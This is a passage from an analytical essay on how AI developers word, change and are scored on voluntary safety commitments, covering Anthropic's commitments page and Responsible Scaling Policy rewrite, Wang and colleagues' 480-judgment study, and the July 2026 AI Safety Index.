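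Such conditions still have some value if the company has to put its judgment in writing. OpenAI's 2025 update contains a clear rule that it can deploy only models with a risk score of "medium" or below after safety measures. OpenAI assigns the score, but an outsider could tell if it published a score of "high" and released the model anyway. Under the same update, a committee of OpenAI's board can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved, but OpenAI doesn't identify any situation in which the committee must do so.

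A promise to follow "best practice" is hard to test because the standard can change. The Seoul signatories agreed to implement "current best practices" and listed eight examples, but nobody is responsible for deciding which practices are best or how current they must be. If the whole industry tests its models badly, a company that does the same may still be following best practice. A company can avoid this problem by naming a document and its edition, which readers can look up. Anthropic does this when it reports meeting ISO/IEC 42001:2023, an international standard for managing AI.

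Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that under the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies "should" establish four layers of control: monitoring of the models, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest. This was an aim with no deadline, so no company could have been late in meeting it.

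On 3 December 2026 the companies' leaders and the government's AI task force agreed on deadlines for four of the Accord's central goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies have until 31 December to hire outside auditors. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported January dates for control standards and board reviews. From 1 January a journalist can ask each of the six companies whether it has an auditor. Anyone checking the answer would need to know the auditor's name and who counts as independent.

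### Rewriting a vague commitment

Someone writing a commitments page can use the same seven questions as a template. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI writes, "We may solicit and obtain input from external experts" to help assess risks. This understates what the company does, since by February 2025 it had already worked with outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. A company that already uses outside testers could promise much more with little change to its practices. The numbers below are only examples.

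| Question | Vague version | Testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Who | "We" | The company and any subsidiary that releases its models |
| What | Perhaps obtain "input" | Give two outside organizations 15 working days to test the model for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks |
| Trigger | None | The first offer of a new model to anyone outside the company, apart from the testers |
| By when | No date | Testing ends before that offer; findings appear within 30 days after it |
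| Evidence | None | The system card names the testers and their dates of access; the testers write the published findings |
| Exceptions | Unlimited | A model that scores below an already tested one on every test in both system cards |
| Changes | The approach may "evolve" | New wording and reasons appear on the page 60 days before they take effect |

Put together, the commitment might read:

> Before we or any subsidiary first offer a new model to anyone outside the company other than testers, we will give two outside organizations 15 working days to test how much it helps with biological weapons and cyberattacks. The system card will list the organizations and their dates of access. Within 30 days of that first offer, we will publish the findings they write. We may skip this for a model that scores below an already tested one on every test in both system cards. We will announce any change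 to this promise, with reasons, 60 days before it takes effect.

This version is longer than the original, but a reader with the system card open could test most of it in ten minutes. The exception is narrow, and outsiders can check it too because it depends on published scores.

Wang and colleagues tried to score companies on the White House commitments. Two of the researchers judged each point separately and disagreed on almost a quarter of them. The team considered the commitments' ambiguous wording a core reason, and then made three recommendations for drafting commitments.

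Their first recommendation is that a commitment be precise, stating its goal and what evidence would be enough to show that the company had met it. They suggest moving finer details to an appendix if necessary to keep the main text readable.

They also want commitments to be targeted. The White House asked all its signatories to protect model weights, including companies that largely don't develop models. They see the 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse as a better example, because these gave Meta and Microsoft different duties to suit their different platforms. Someone writing a page should therefore explain which parts of a joint pledge apply to the company, rather than copy the whole pledge. The rewritten commitment above would make no sense for a business that only builds products on other companies' models, because such a business has no new model to hand over.

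Finally, commitments should be publicly verifiable. Developers can arrange this most easily when drafting a commitment, by promising an action that produces a document. Wang and colleagues accept that publishing every detail of how a company protects its weights could make them less safe, so the public evidence for some promises must be indirect.

### When looser wording is better

One good reason for companies to resist this much precision is that the science keeps changing. Both White House texts describe the evaluation of models as "an open area of scientific inquiry", and the Seoul signatories reserved the right to change their approaches for the same reason. OpenAI calls its work on harmful manipulation "exploratory" and thinks monitoring a model after release may address this risk better than testing it beforehand. If a company with that view had promised in 2023 to run a particular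 manipulation test before every release, it would now have to either run a test it didn't think was useful or break its promise.

Keeping a precise promise can also increase risk. Suppose the company in the example has a new model that is slightly more capable than the old one and much harder to misuse. The promise would keep the new model off the market for 15 working days while customers went on using the more dangerous one. OpenAI's framework avoids this problem for its Model Reports by requiring no update if the model is "similarly safe or safer", but then the company has to judge what is safer, and outsiders again have no clear test of whether it kept its promise. A company could also technically keep the promise in the example by giving the full 15 days to two friendly organizations with little expertise.

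Wang and colleagues grant that voluntary commitments offer flexibility. Companies can try different approaches, pursue aims other than avoiding legal risk, and use one approach across several countries. A company that expects embarrassment over every missed date will promise fewer dates, and may prefer to publish non-binding goals, as Anthropic has done with some of its safety plans.

These objections are strongest against promises of precise methods and much weaker against promises of precise dates, names and publications. A company can say who tested a model and when, even as the science of evaluation changes. If a method becomes outdated, a good rule for making changes lets the company replace it in public, as the Seoul text requires. Wang and colleagues argue convincingly that a company can stay flexible and still tell people what it is trying to achieve. Gaming is a real problem, but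 if the company must name its testers, critics can at least object to the choice.

Bright lines therefore suit promises about events outsiders can see, such as publishing a report, announcing a change, naming an auditor or paying for something. They also suit simple bans, such as never releasing a new model without a system card. They are poorly suited to deciding how much risk is acceptable, whether testing has been thorough enough or what to do in an emergency. For those decisions, a company can leave the judgment open but commit to when it will decide and what it will publish. Anthropic's Risk Reports work this way. No rule could settle in advance whether the company should keep developing its models, but it has committed to explaining its answer publicly at least every six months.

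## Keeping a record of the page and spotting changes

A precise promise is of little use to outsiders who can't prove how it was worded at the time. A company can edit its web page whenever it likes, and visitors see only the latest version. Suppose that in January a company promised to publish a report every six months, and in September it changed the page to promise one every twelve months without having published any. Someone who first visited in October would conclude that the company was on schedule, although it had missed a deadline in July.

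Anthropic links to three archived copies at the bottom of its commitments page, one for each half-year from January 2025 to June 2026. Anthropic chooses which day each copy preserves, and the page has no change log, so readers have to find the differences themselves. No archive covers 2024, when the page opened. The newest archive has two conflicting labels, January to June 2026 and July to December 2025, so readers may want to open the file before citing it. Outsiders can fill these gaps with their own copies, which nobody at the company can edit.

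### Saving and comparing copies

It is best to save each version of a page twice, as an image or PDF and as plain text. The image shows what a visitor saw, while the text is easier to search and compare. Text alone can lose material, as in a plain-text copy of Anthropic's July 2026 page that has the heading for the closing list of commitments but not the list itself. Each file also needs a note of the web address and when the page was saved, because the page's own date may be wrong.

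A public web archive should have a copy too. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine will save most public pages on request and record the date. A company will find that copy much harder to dispute than a critic's screenshot, because the archive has no stake in the argument. The archive may also have copies from before the critic started watching.

The shorter the change a record needs to catch, the more often someone must save the page. If a promise disappears for *L* days, starting on a random day, and someone saves the page every *d* days, the chance that at least one copy shows the gap is *L*/*d*, or 100% once *L* is at least *d*. Weekly copies would always catch a week-long removal, while copies every 30 days would catch it about 23% of the time and half-yearly copies about 4%. Frequent copies also date a change more exactly, because the record shows only that it happened between the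 last copy with the old text and the first with the new.

Software can save copies of a page automatically. Open Terms Archive's *GenAI EU*, a public collection of AI companies' policies, has tracked 56 documents from 12 services since November 2025 and checks them twice a day. It focuses on the rules for using AI products, so readers would need to check whether it includes a particular commitments page. Relying entirely on someone else's tracker is risky because it can shut down. Open Terms Archive's *Generative AI Contrib*, a collection that Sciences Po's law clinic started for a research project, covered 48 services. Volunteers took over when the project ended, and tracking stopped in December 2025.

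A comparison program can mark every word that differs between two copies. Text extracted from a PDF often has stray line breaks and may be missing lines from the top of a page, which the program will report as deletions. Checking each apparent deletion against the image eliminates most false alarms.

The real differences belong in a log that separates changes of wording, changes of scope and deletions. A change of wording leaves the company's duty as it was. A change of scope makes the same duty cover more or fewer cases, often through a new exception. A deletion removes the duty. Without these categories, a critic may mistake a rewording for a broken promise, or miss a lost promise among dozens of rewordings. The log also needs to include new promises, or every company will seem to be only cutting back its commitments.

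The number of words changed is a poor guide to a change's importance. OpenAI once deleted "military and warfare" from its usage policy, the rules for what customers may do with its models. The deletion left customers unsure whether military use was still banned. AI Now Institute's *OpenAI quietly deletes ban on using ChatGPT for military and warfare* quotes the institute's managing director, Sarah Myers West, who considered the remaining language vague.

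### Three versions of Anthropic's page

Three versions of Anthropic's page, dated 19 November 2024, 28 August 2025 and 23 July 2026, make a good test of this method. The earliest date is unreliable but still serves as a label. The table shows where each source commitment appears. For July 2026, it covers only the "Related Commitments" tags because the text copy lacks the closing list.

| Source commitment | November 2024 | August 2025 | July 2026 (tags only) |
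|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima code | List and tags | List and tags | Yes |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | List and tags | List and tags | Yes |
| Seoul AI Business Pledge | List and tags | List and tags | Yes |
| White House commitments, 2023 | List only | List only | No |
| Munich elections accord | List and tags | List and tags | Yes |
| Thorn child-safety principles | List and tags | List and tags | Yes |
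| White House image-based sexual abuse commitments | List and tags | List and tags | Yes |
| Christchurch Call | List and tags | List and tags | Yes |
| Trusted Tech Alliance | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi commitments | No | No | Yes |

The 2023 White House commitments have no tag, but they had none in earlier versions either, so logging them as a deletion in July 2026 would be a mistake.

The entries themselves changed much more than the list of agreements. These are some of the differences worth logging:

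| Subject | Earlier text | Later text | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| System cards | One "with each new model release" (2024) | One "with each new model family release" (2025) | Scope, narrower |
| Outside testers | "We work with independent organizations" (2024) | "We have worked with a variety of independent organizations" (2025) | Wording |
| Storage of outside testers' data | Tests use "zero data retention" settings (2025) | The same, "when eligible" (2026) | Scope, new exception |
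| Training on customers' data | None by default (2024) | Customers "can choose to opt-out" (2026) | Deletion of the default |
| Dangerous capabilities | "Intolerable levels of risk" under current safeguards (2024) | Thresholds correspond to required safeguards (2025) | Deletion of an explanation |
| Staff concerns | Nothing (2024) | Three channels for reporting them (2025) | Addition |

The change to training on customers' data probably affects the most people. Anthropic originally stated that it didn't train its models on users' submissions by default, including those from users of the free version. The July 2026 page describes an opt-out instead, which means Anthropic may use the data of customers who do nothing. The page doesn't mention that the default used to be the opposite.

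The change to system cards is harder to judge. The earliest version contained both wordings, so Anthropic may have been correcting an inconsistency rather than weakening a commitment. Either way, a critic complaining about a missing card needs to know which wording applied when the model came out.

The word "intolerable" matters because the entry's only tag is for the Seoul commitments, which call for thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable. The earliest version showed that Anthropic regarded its thresholds as meeting that description. That explanation was gone from the page by August 2025, though the thresholds remained.

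Passages that barely change can also be informative. In the earliest version, Anthropic was "implementing" a tool to detect intimate images shared without consent. In August 2025 it was implementing that tool and another for new child sexual abuse material. By July 2026 the second tool was running on Claude.ai, but Anthropic was still implementing the first. A program that highlights only differences would not show that the first tool had remained unfinished over those 11 months, so a log should also list unfinished work to check at each visit.

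### The commitments that disappeared in March 2025

The 2023 White House commitments were missing from Anthropic's list for part of the time between the two earlier versions, so someone comparing only those versions would wrongly conclude that the commitments had been listed throughout.

In early March 2025, the watchdog group The Midas Project noticed that commitments were missing from Anthropic's page and described the change in a series of posts on X. According to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025), the missing text included promises to share information across the industry about managing AI risks and to research bias and discrimination. The commitments on image-based sexual abuse were still there. The group evidently had a record of the earlier page, since it could name what had been removed and what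 remained. It also noticed that the page had been renamed from "Tracking Voluntary Commitments" to "Transparency Hub".

The removal could be read as political because President Trump had recently revoked Biden's executive order on AI and several technology companies had been removing language about diversity from their websites. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied to the posts, "This isn't a change in substance and has caused some confusion". He added that the company was working on a fix and still followed the White House commitments. People of Color in Tech understood him to mean that the removal was unintentional, but in the words it quotes, he only denies a change in substance.

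The later record mostly supports Clark. The commitments were back on the list by August 2025, and the change of name makes an accident during a redesign plausible. But he gave his assurance in a reply on X, so someone who read only Anthropic's page would not have learned that the commitments had disappeared or that the company still meant to keep them. An inventory should include his reply as a separate statement.

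Anthropic's half-yearly archives now offer some protection against another such removal. The first archive covers the six months in which the list was removed, but a single copy from that period could easily show the list intact. A one-line note on the page giving the dates of the error and the repair would have been more useful.

### A promise dropped in the open

Almost a year later, Anthropic made a much bigger change, and announced it. Since 2023, its main safety policy had included a pledge to hold back models that it couldn't make safe enough. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opens with a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without "safety and security measures that will keep risks below acceptable levels".

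Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer includes that pledge. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations call for a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

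It still promises to delay development or release in certain situations involving a "highly capable" model, meaning a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into a single year. The first three situations in this table come from an appendix, and the bottom row shows a case they don't cover.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
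| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor is close or ahead, and at least one has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

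The gap is large because it covers the situation that led Anthropic to rewrite the policy. Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It accepts that this hasn't happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, telling *Time* more bluntly that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

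Anthropic's other reason was that its thresholds had become hard to apply. It writes that it can't yet specify in advance which tests would show that a model had crossed one, or which safeguards would then be enough. A pledge that depends on a threshold gives little protection if nobody can tell when a model has reached it. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automating AI research, but warned that such decisions required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

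The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which weaker commitments speed up AI development, which gives companies more reason to weaken them further. The AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* reports that Heidy Khlaaf of the research group thought Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. The more general objection is that a promise to stop matters only when stopping means giving up something significant. A company with no serious rivals gives up little by pausing, so if it drops the promise once it has rivals and would lose a lot by pausing, the promise never offered much assurance.

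Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defends the rewrite in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving his own views. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He also grants that people could easily get the impression that the company had bound itself. His defence answers the charge that Anthropic broke its word, but it also supports the critics' view that the pledge was weak. Anyone who copied the pledge into an inventory without the warning would have overestimated its strength for more than two years.

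GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reaches the most persuasive conclusion, that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments on paper that it won't follow. Anthropic also withdrew the pledge before it had to act on it, which gave governments and competitors some warning. But GovAI worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

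Anthropic has added a requirement to publish regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public goals for its safety work. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic promises to keep old roadmaps online and to try not to lower a goal merely because it can't meet it. An outsider can compare one roadmap with the next and ask about any goal that has become easier. Comparing roadmaps is simpler than deciding whether a risk was "acceptable", but the roadmaps are a poor substitute for a promise to stop.

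### How well the change was recorded

Under version 3.0, Anthropic promises to publish any new version by the day it takes effect and to record the differences in a change log. The log covers version 3.0 in two sentences, one describing it as a "comprehensive rewrite" and one linking to an explanation elsewhere. Anthropic's page of past versions has redlines (copies with every edit marked) for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0. A redline of a complete rewrite might be nearly unreadable. A short list of the promises Anthropic had kept, weakened or dropped would have been much more helpful.

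The commitments page is worse at showing changes. Its July 2026 version says only that Anthropic updated the policy in February "to reflect our current understanding of AI and mitigating catastrophic risk". It also repeats, word for word from 2024, that Anthropic will add safeguards when models reach certain thresholds. Someone comparing only versions of this page would find one harmless-looking new sentence and miss that the company had dropped its best-known promise. The record therefore needs copies of the policies behind the page as well as the page.

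A summary of changes can be incomplete even when the full change log is good. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for the next level of safeguards by the time it developed models that needed the current level. The policy's change log records this change and Anthropic's reason, that capability thresholds don't fall naturally into levels. The note about the same revision on Anthropic's page of past versions omits the change and lists only a new commitment to reconsider the thresholds.

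Detailed records help the company too. After version 3.0 came out, readers pointed out that Anthropic's definition of doubling the pace of AI progress could refer either to AI's capabilities or to researchers' productivity. In version 3.1, Anthropic specified that it meant capabilities. It also clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought that appropriate, even where the policy didn't require it.

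The British government's page for the Seoul commitments shows when it was first published and last updated, with a line about what changed, and visitors can sign up for emails. That is better notice than Anthropic's commitments page gives, but it is still not enough, because the entry for 7 February 2025 doesn't name the organizations that joined. To identify them, a reader has to compare the current list with an older one, such as AGORA's copy.

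OpenAI promises to log material changes to its Frontier Governance Framework within 30 days, with reasons. This is stronger than the Seoul commitments, which set no deadline. Under them, companies' approaches "may evolve", and the companies will explain any changes and their reasons "through public updates". A blog post a year later would arguably be enough, and the companies don't have to show the old wording beside the new.

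It is also unclear how much the Seoul clause lets companies change. The approaches it refers to are those in the agreement's eight numbered paragraphs, which include the promise to hold back a model that can't be made safe enough. The clause might let a company drop even that promise if it explained why, or it might only let the company change how it sets thresholds or tests models while keeping the promise itself. The stricter reading seems better, because otherwise the agreement would commit its signatories to little more than explaining themselves. If that reading is correct, Anthropic's rewrite of its policy didn't release the company from its Seoul promises. In July 2026, Anthropic's page still listed the Seoul commitments under the entry on the policy.

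### What notice a page should give

A company changing a compliance framework has to follow SB 53's rule on modifications, but on a voluntary page it can set its own. A good rule would be to announce any change of scope or deletion before it takes effect, with the old text, the new text and the reason. Corrections of wording can go in the log on the same day. For the February 2026 change, an entry on Anthropic's commitments page might have read:

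> **24 February 2026 (deletion).** We have withdrawn our promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless our safeguards keep the risk acceptable. We now promise to delay only in the situations listed in Appendix A of the new policy, because we do not think a pause by one company would make the world safer if others continued. The old text is in version 2.2. We made a similar promise in Seoul in 2024, and we explain here whether we still consider ourselves bound by it.

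This would take perhaps an hour to write, and readers would learn that the promise had gone without needing a comparison program. The last sentence matters most to anyone keeping an inventory, because changing one document doesn't change a similar promise in another.

If a company announces a change to a promise, critics can't fairly accuse it of hiding the change. From the date the change takes effect, they should judge the company's conduct against the new wording, unless another promise still applies. They can still argue that the new promise is worse.

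Developers should be judged by the version of the policy in force at the time, even if the rule has since changed. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days after the three-month deadline in its policy. It extended the interval to six months in the new version, explaining that the shorter one led to rushed testing. The reason is sensible, the delay was trivial and Anthropic reported it voluntarily, but the log should still show a missed deadline under the first version and a longer deadline in the second.

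## Scoring developers on whether they kept their promises

Anthropic's late evaluations in 2024 involved one promise and one deadline, so checking that promise only required comparing two dates. Journalists and legislators often have broader questions, such as whether OpenAI keeps its promises better than Google does. Answering that means judging dozens of promises and combining the results. Wang and colleagues did this for the 2023 White House commitments, and theirs is probably the most detailed attempt so far.

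### From eight commitments to 480 judgments

Each White House commitment contains several promises, so the researchers split the eight commitments into 30 indicators. An indicator is a yes-or-no question, based on a verbatim passage of the White House text, that can be answered from public evidence. The commitment on public reporting produced seven indicators, while the one on rewarding outsiders who report flaws produced two. Scoring 16 companies on all 30 indicators took 480 judgments, each worth one point or zero.

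The seventh commitment, on research into risks to society, is a good example. In its main sentence, companies "commit generally" to four things that became indicators:

| Indicator | What earned the point | Companies that earned it |
|---|---|---|
| Empower trust and safety teams | Naming such a team, with evidence that it has the means to act on risks | 2 |
| Advance AI safety research | Producing research, or tools for safeguards and safety tests | 12 |
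| Advance privacy | Reducing privacy risks in what models write or in stored user data | 10 |
| Protect children | Working with groups such as Thorn against child sexual abuse material | 11 |

The first column comes from the White House and the second from Wang and colleagues. Other researchers could reasonably have written different tests. For example, "protecting children" might also mean watching how young children use chatbots. The sentence ends with a fifth promise, to work to "proactively manage the risks of AI", which has no indicator of its own and which probably any company could claim to be keeping.

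The researchers accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, which ruled out leaks and journalism. They collected each company's main documents, then used Perplexity, an AI search engine, to look for anything they had missed on each question. Two researchers did the scoring and gave a source and a quotation for each judgment. They disagreed on 117 judgments, which all four researchers discussed until they reached agreement. When a question concerned a particular model, they used the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1. They published a reason for every score, so a company that objects to a zero can see what the researchers were looking for.

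### The results

A company's score is the number of indicators it met, divided by 30. OpenAI came first with 25, or 83%:

| Commitment | OpenAI's points | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 of 3 | |
| Sharing information | 4 of 4 | |
| Protecting model weights | 2 of 3 | A program to detect insider threats |
| Rewarding reports of flaws | 2 of 2 | |
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 of 4 | |
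| Public reporting | 5 of 7 | The model's limitations; its appropriate uses |
| Research on risks to society | 3 of 4 | Empowering trust and safety teams |
| Society's greatest challenges | 2 of 3 | Helping citizens understand AI |

Anthropic followed with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with four points, or 13%. It earned two of them for joining a government-run consortium on AI safety and for describing what its models can do, which all 16 companies did. Apple had signed the commitments only five months before the evidence cutoff, while the others had signed more than 15 months before it.

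The average score in the study's abstract differs between versions. Wang and colleagues report 53% in the full version and 54% in the conference proceedings, although the results section in the proceedings still has 53.3%. The individual scores add up to 256 out of 480 points, which is 53.3%.

The figures for protecting model weights have a bigger inconsistency. Both abstracts give an average of 17% and say 11 companies scored zero. The introduction includes Palantir among the 11, but the detailed scores give Palantir all three points. That leaves ten zeros and raises the average to 23%, the figure in the results section. By either count, most companies published nothing convincing about how they protect their weights, but a critic of Palantir would first need to find out which of its scores is correct.

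Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Wang and colleagues accepted membership as proof that a company shares information, which gave each member two points, but this explains little of the gap. Without the two information-sharing indicators, the averages would be 73% and 42%. The members had also published much more about their other promises.

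### What a zero means

A zero means the researchers found no public evidence good enough for a point, not that the company broke its promise. Adobe, for instance, has 19 zeros. For ten, the only explanation is "No relevant evidence found". For the other nine, the researchers found something but considered it insufficient. Adobe conducted internal red-teaming of Firefly, its image generator, but got no point because it was unclear which risks the tests covered.

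Searches can also miss evidence. Wang and colleagues found nothing relevant on Anthropic and privacy, yet the version of Anthropic's commitments page dated November 2024 includes a statement that the company didn't train its models on users' submissions by default. That date is unreliable, so Anthropic may have added the statement after the study's cutoff for evidence. If the statement was there before the cutoff, Anthropic arguably deserved the point.

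A score of zero should worry a reader more when a company that kept its promise would be likely to leave public evidence of it. Suppose a reader starts out 70% confident that a company kept each of two promises, and that a company always scores zero on a promise it broke.

- **Rewards for reporting flaws.** A company has to tell people about a reward for it to work, so suppose researchers would find a real one 95% of the time. If they find nothing, the reader's confidence should fall from 70% to about 10%. The calculation is 0.7 × 0.05 ÷ (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3).
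- **Protection of model weights.** A company has good reasons to keep its defences secret, so suppose researchers would find evidence of real protection only 20% of the time. A zero should then lower the reader's confidence only to 65%, or 0.7 × 0.8 ÷ (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3).

These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the study's result on reporting flaws is more damaging. Eight companies scored zero there, and the average was 34%. Even so, some programs are easy to miss because they are invitation-only, as one of Anthropic's was. On model weights, Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company earned each of the three points, so others could probably publish more without helping thieves. That is a good argument against so much secrecy, but it doesn't show that the silent companies left their weights unprotected.

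Public reporting is different because the promise was to publish. If a company promised to report a model's limitations and no such report exists, the company has broken its promise. Only 40 of the study's 224 zeros concern public reporting. The other 184, more than four-fifths, are for promises that a company could have kept without telling anyone.

By these criteria, OpenAI kept between 83% and 93% of its promises, and Apple between 13% and 80%. The upper figures assume that the companies kept every promise for which they scored zero outside public reporting. Apple's low score is strong evidence that it published little, but only weak evidence about most of what it did.

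Even a zero for public reporting can be disputed. Microsoft lost a point because its report on Phi-4, the model the researchers treated as its flagship, had no safety results for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. But the July 2023 text that Microsoft signed covered only models more powerful than the industry's best. Phi-4 is a small model, so Microsoft could argue that the promise never applied to it.

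### Who controls the evidence

Wang and colleagues considered it fair to rely on companies' own publications, because each company then controls its score by deciding what to publish. But a company can raise its score by writing more about its work without doing any more of it, and a company that does the work but says little about it gets no credit.

The researchers didn't simply accept companies' claims. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models. The researchers gave it no credit for that because they required sharing beyond what was already public, but Meta earned the point through the Frontier Model Forum. Salesforce cited its rewards for finding security flaws but got no point because it hadn't specified that the program covered its AI systems.

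The researchers were more generous when some of a company's actions supported a promise and others undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They chose to credit any constructive step that met a minimum standard. This kept the scoring consistent, but a company can get the point for "protecting children" while doing things that many people would consider harmful to children.

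Asking companies directly has the same weakness, because the results depend on what the companies choose to disclose. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier check in which *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories what they had done in the year since signing. Six replied, and the magazine found more progress on red-teaming and watermarks than on sharing information or public reporting.

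### How points and weights change a ranking

Yes-or-no scoring doesn't show how much each company did. Nvidia and Stability AI each earned the point for outside red-teaming by taking part in a public challenge. OpenAI earned the same point for setting up a network of outside experts to help assess its risks. A scale from zero to three would have distinguished these efforts, but it would also have given the researchers more to disagree about.

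Companies can also earn points for promises that don't apply to them. Those whose flagship models produce no sound or images automatically got all four points for marking AI-generated content. Without those four questions, Anthropic's score would fall from 80% to 77%, level with Google's, and Nvidia's would fall from 50% to 42%.

The scoring weights matter even more. Every indicator counts equally, so public reporting makes up 23% of the score and protecting model weights only 10%. Reporting counts for more than twice as much because the White House text has more clauses about it, not because anyone decided it was that much more important than security.

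An invented example shows how this can change who wins. Two companies have each made eight promises about reporting and two about security:

| | Reporting promises kept | Security promises kept | Score if all count equally | Score if security counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 8 | 0 | 80% | 57% |
| Company B | 5 | 2 | 70% | 79% |

Company A scores higher if all ten promises count equally. Company B scores higher if a security promise counts for more than one and a half times as much as a reporting promise. Someone worried about the theft of a dangerous model would probably give security promises at least that much weight, while someone who wants better information for customers might not.

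The same thing happens with two real companies in the study. Google met 23 indicators and Microsoft 22, so Google leads 77% to 73%. Wang and colleagues also give each company's average across the eight commitments, which weights every commitment equally, however many indicators it has. By that measure, Microsoft leads 74% to 72%. Microsoft did better on rewarding reports of flaws. That commitment has two indicators, and each counts three and a half times as much in the average as an indicator for public reporting.

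Both methods are reasonable, so the study doesn't show which of the two companies did better. A lead of one point would mean little anyway, because the researchers initially disagreed on 117 judgments. The broader pattern is more reliable, with OpenAI first, Anthropic second and Apple last by either method.

### The review of July 2026

Scores based on evidence from 2024 don't show how companies are behaving now. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), which public radio stations carried on 7 July 2026, describes a newer "third-party review", the Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index twice a year. The guest on the program was a correspondent for Axios, which covered the same index in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges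 even as capabilities grow* (2026). The radio item and the article both report the index's grades, so the three are not separate findings.

The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using companies' publications, test results, news reports and a 35-question survey. It organized the evidence under 37 indicators in six categories. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades, though not every expert graded every category. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them for each category. A company's overall score is the average of its six category scores.

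| Company | Overall grade | Score, July 2026 | Score, July 2025 | Safety frameworks | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.64 | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.10 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 1.76 | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.06 | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D- | 0.88 | 0.62 | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | Not graded | D- | No |
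| xAI | F | 0.65 | 1.23 | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 0.37 | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | F | No |

OpenAI's score is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, although one sentence in the institute's report gives it a C+. The weakest category was existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. No company got better than a D+ in this category. Fortune (2025) reported that the companies had received Ds and Fs in it in the previous edition.

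The finding that made headlines was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic did so when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, one reviewer noted that OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework lets it adjust its requirements depending on what competitors do, and that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. In its summary, the institute says only that Meta had "backslid", so anyone who wants to repeat that charge should first compare the old and new versions of Meta's framework.

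Anthropic announced its new policy and explained its reasons, so WBUR's report that the companies had "quietly" backed away is wrong about Anthropic. Weakening a promise is also different from breaking one, and the index contains much more evidence that companies weakened their pledges than that they broke pledges still in force.

### How far to trust the index

The four companies that weakened their pledges all scored higher in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 edition than in the one a year earlier. The indicators and the panel changed somewhat in between, so Anthropic's gain of 0.02 is not evidence of improvement. Still, a reader who followed only the overall scores would not have known that these companies had withdrawn some of their most important promises.

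This can happen because the index grades safety practices in general. A company that had promised nothing could score well if it tested its models thoroughly and published the results. Some indicators have little to do with keeping promises, such as whether a company answered the institute's own survey or endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe. Others give credit for signing a pledge. Four companies had no published safety framework but got slightly higher grades in that category for having signed relevant commitments.

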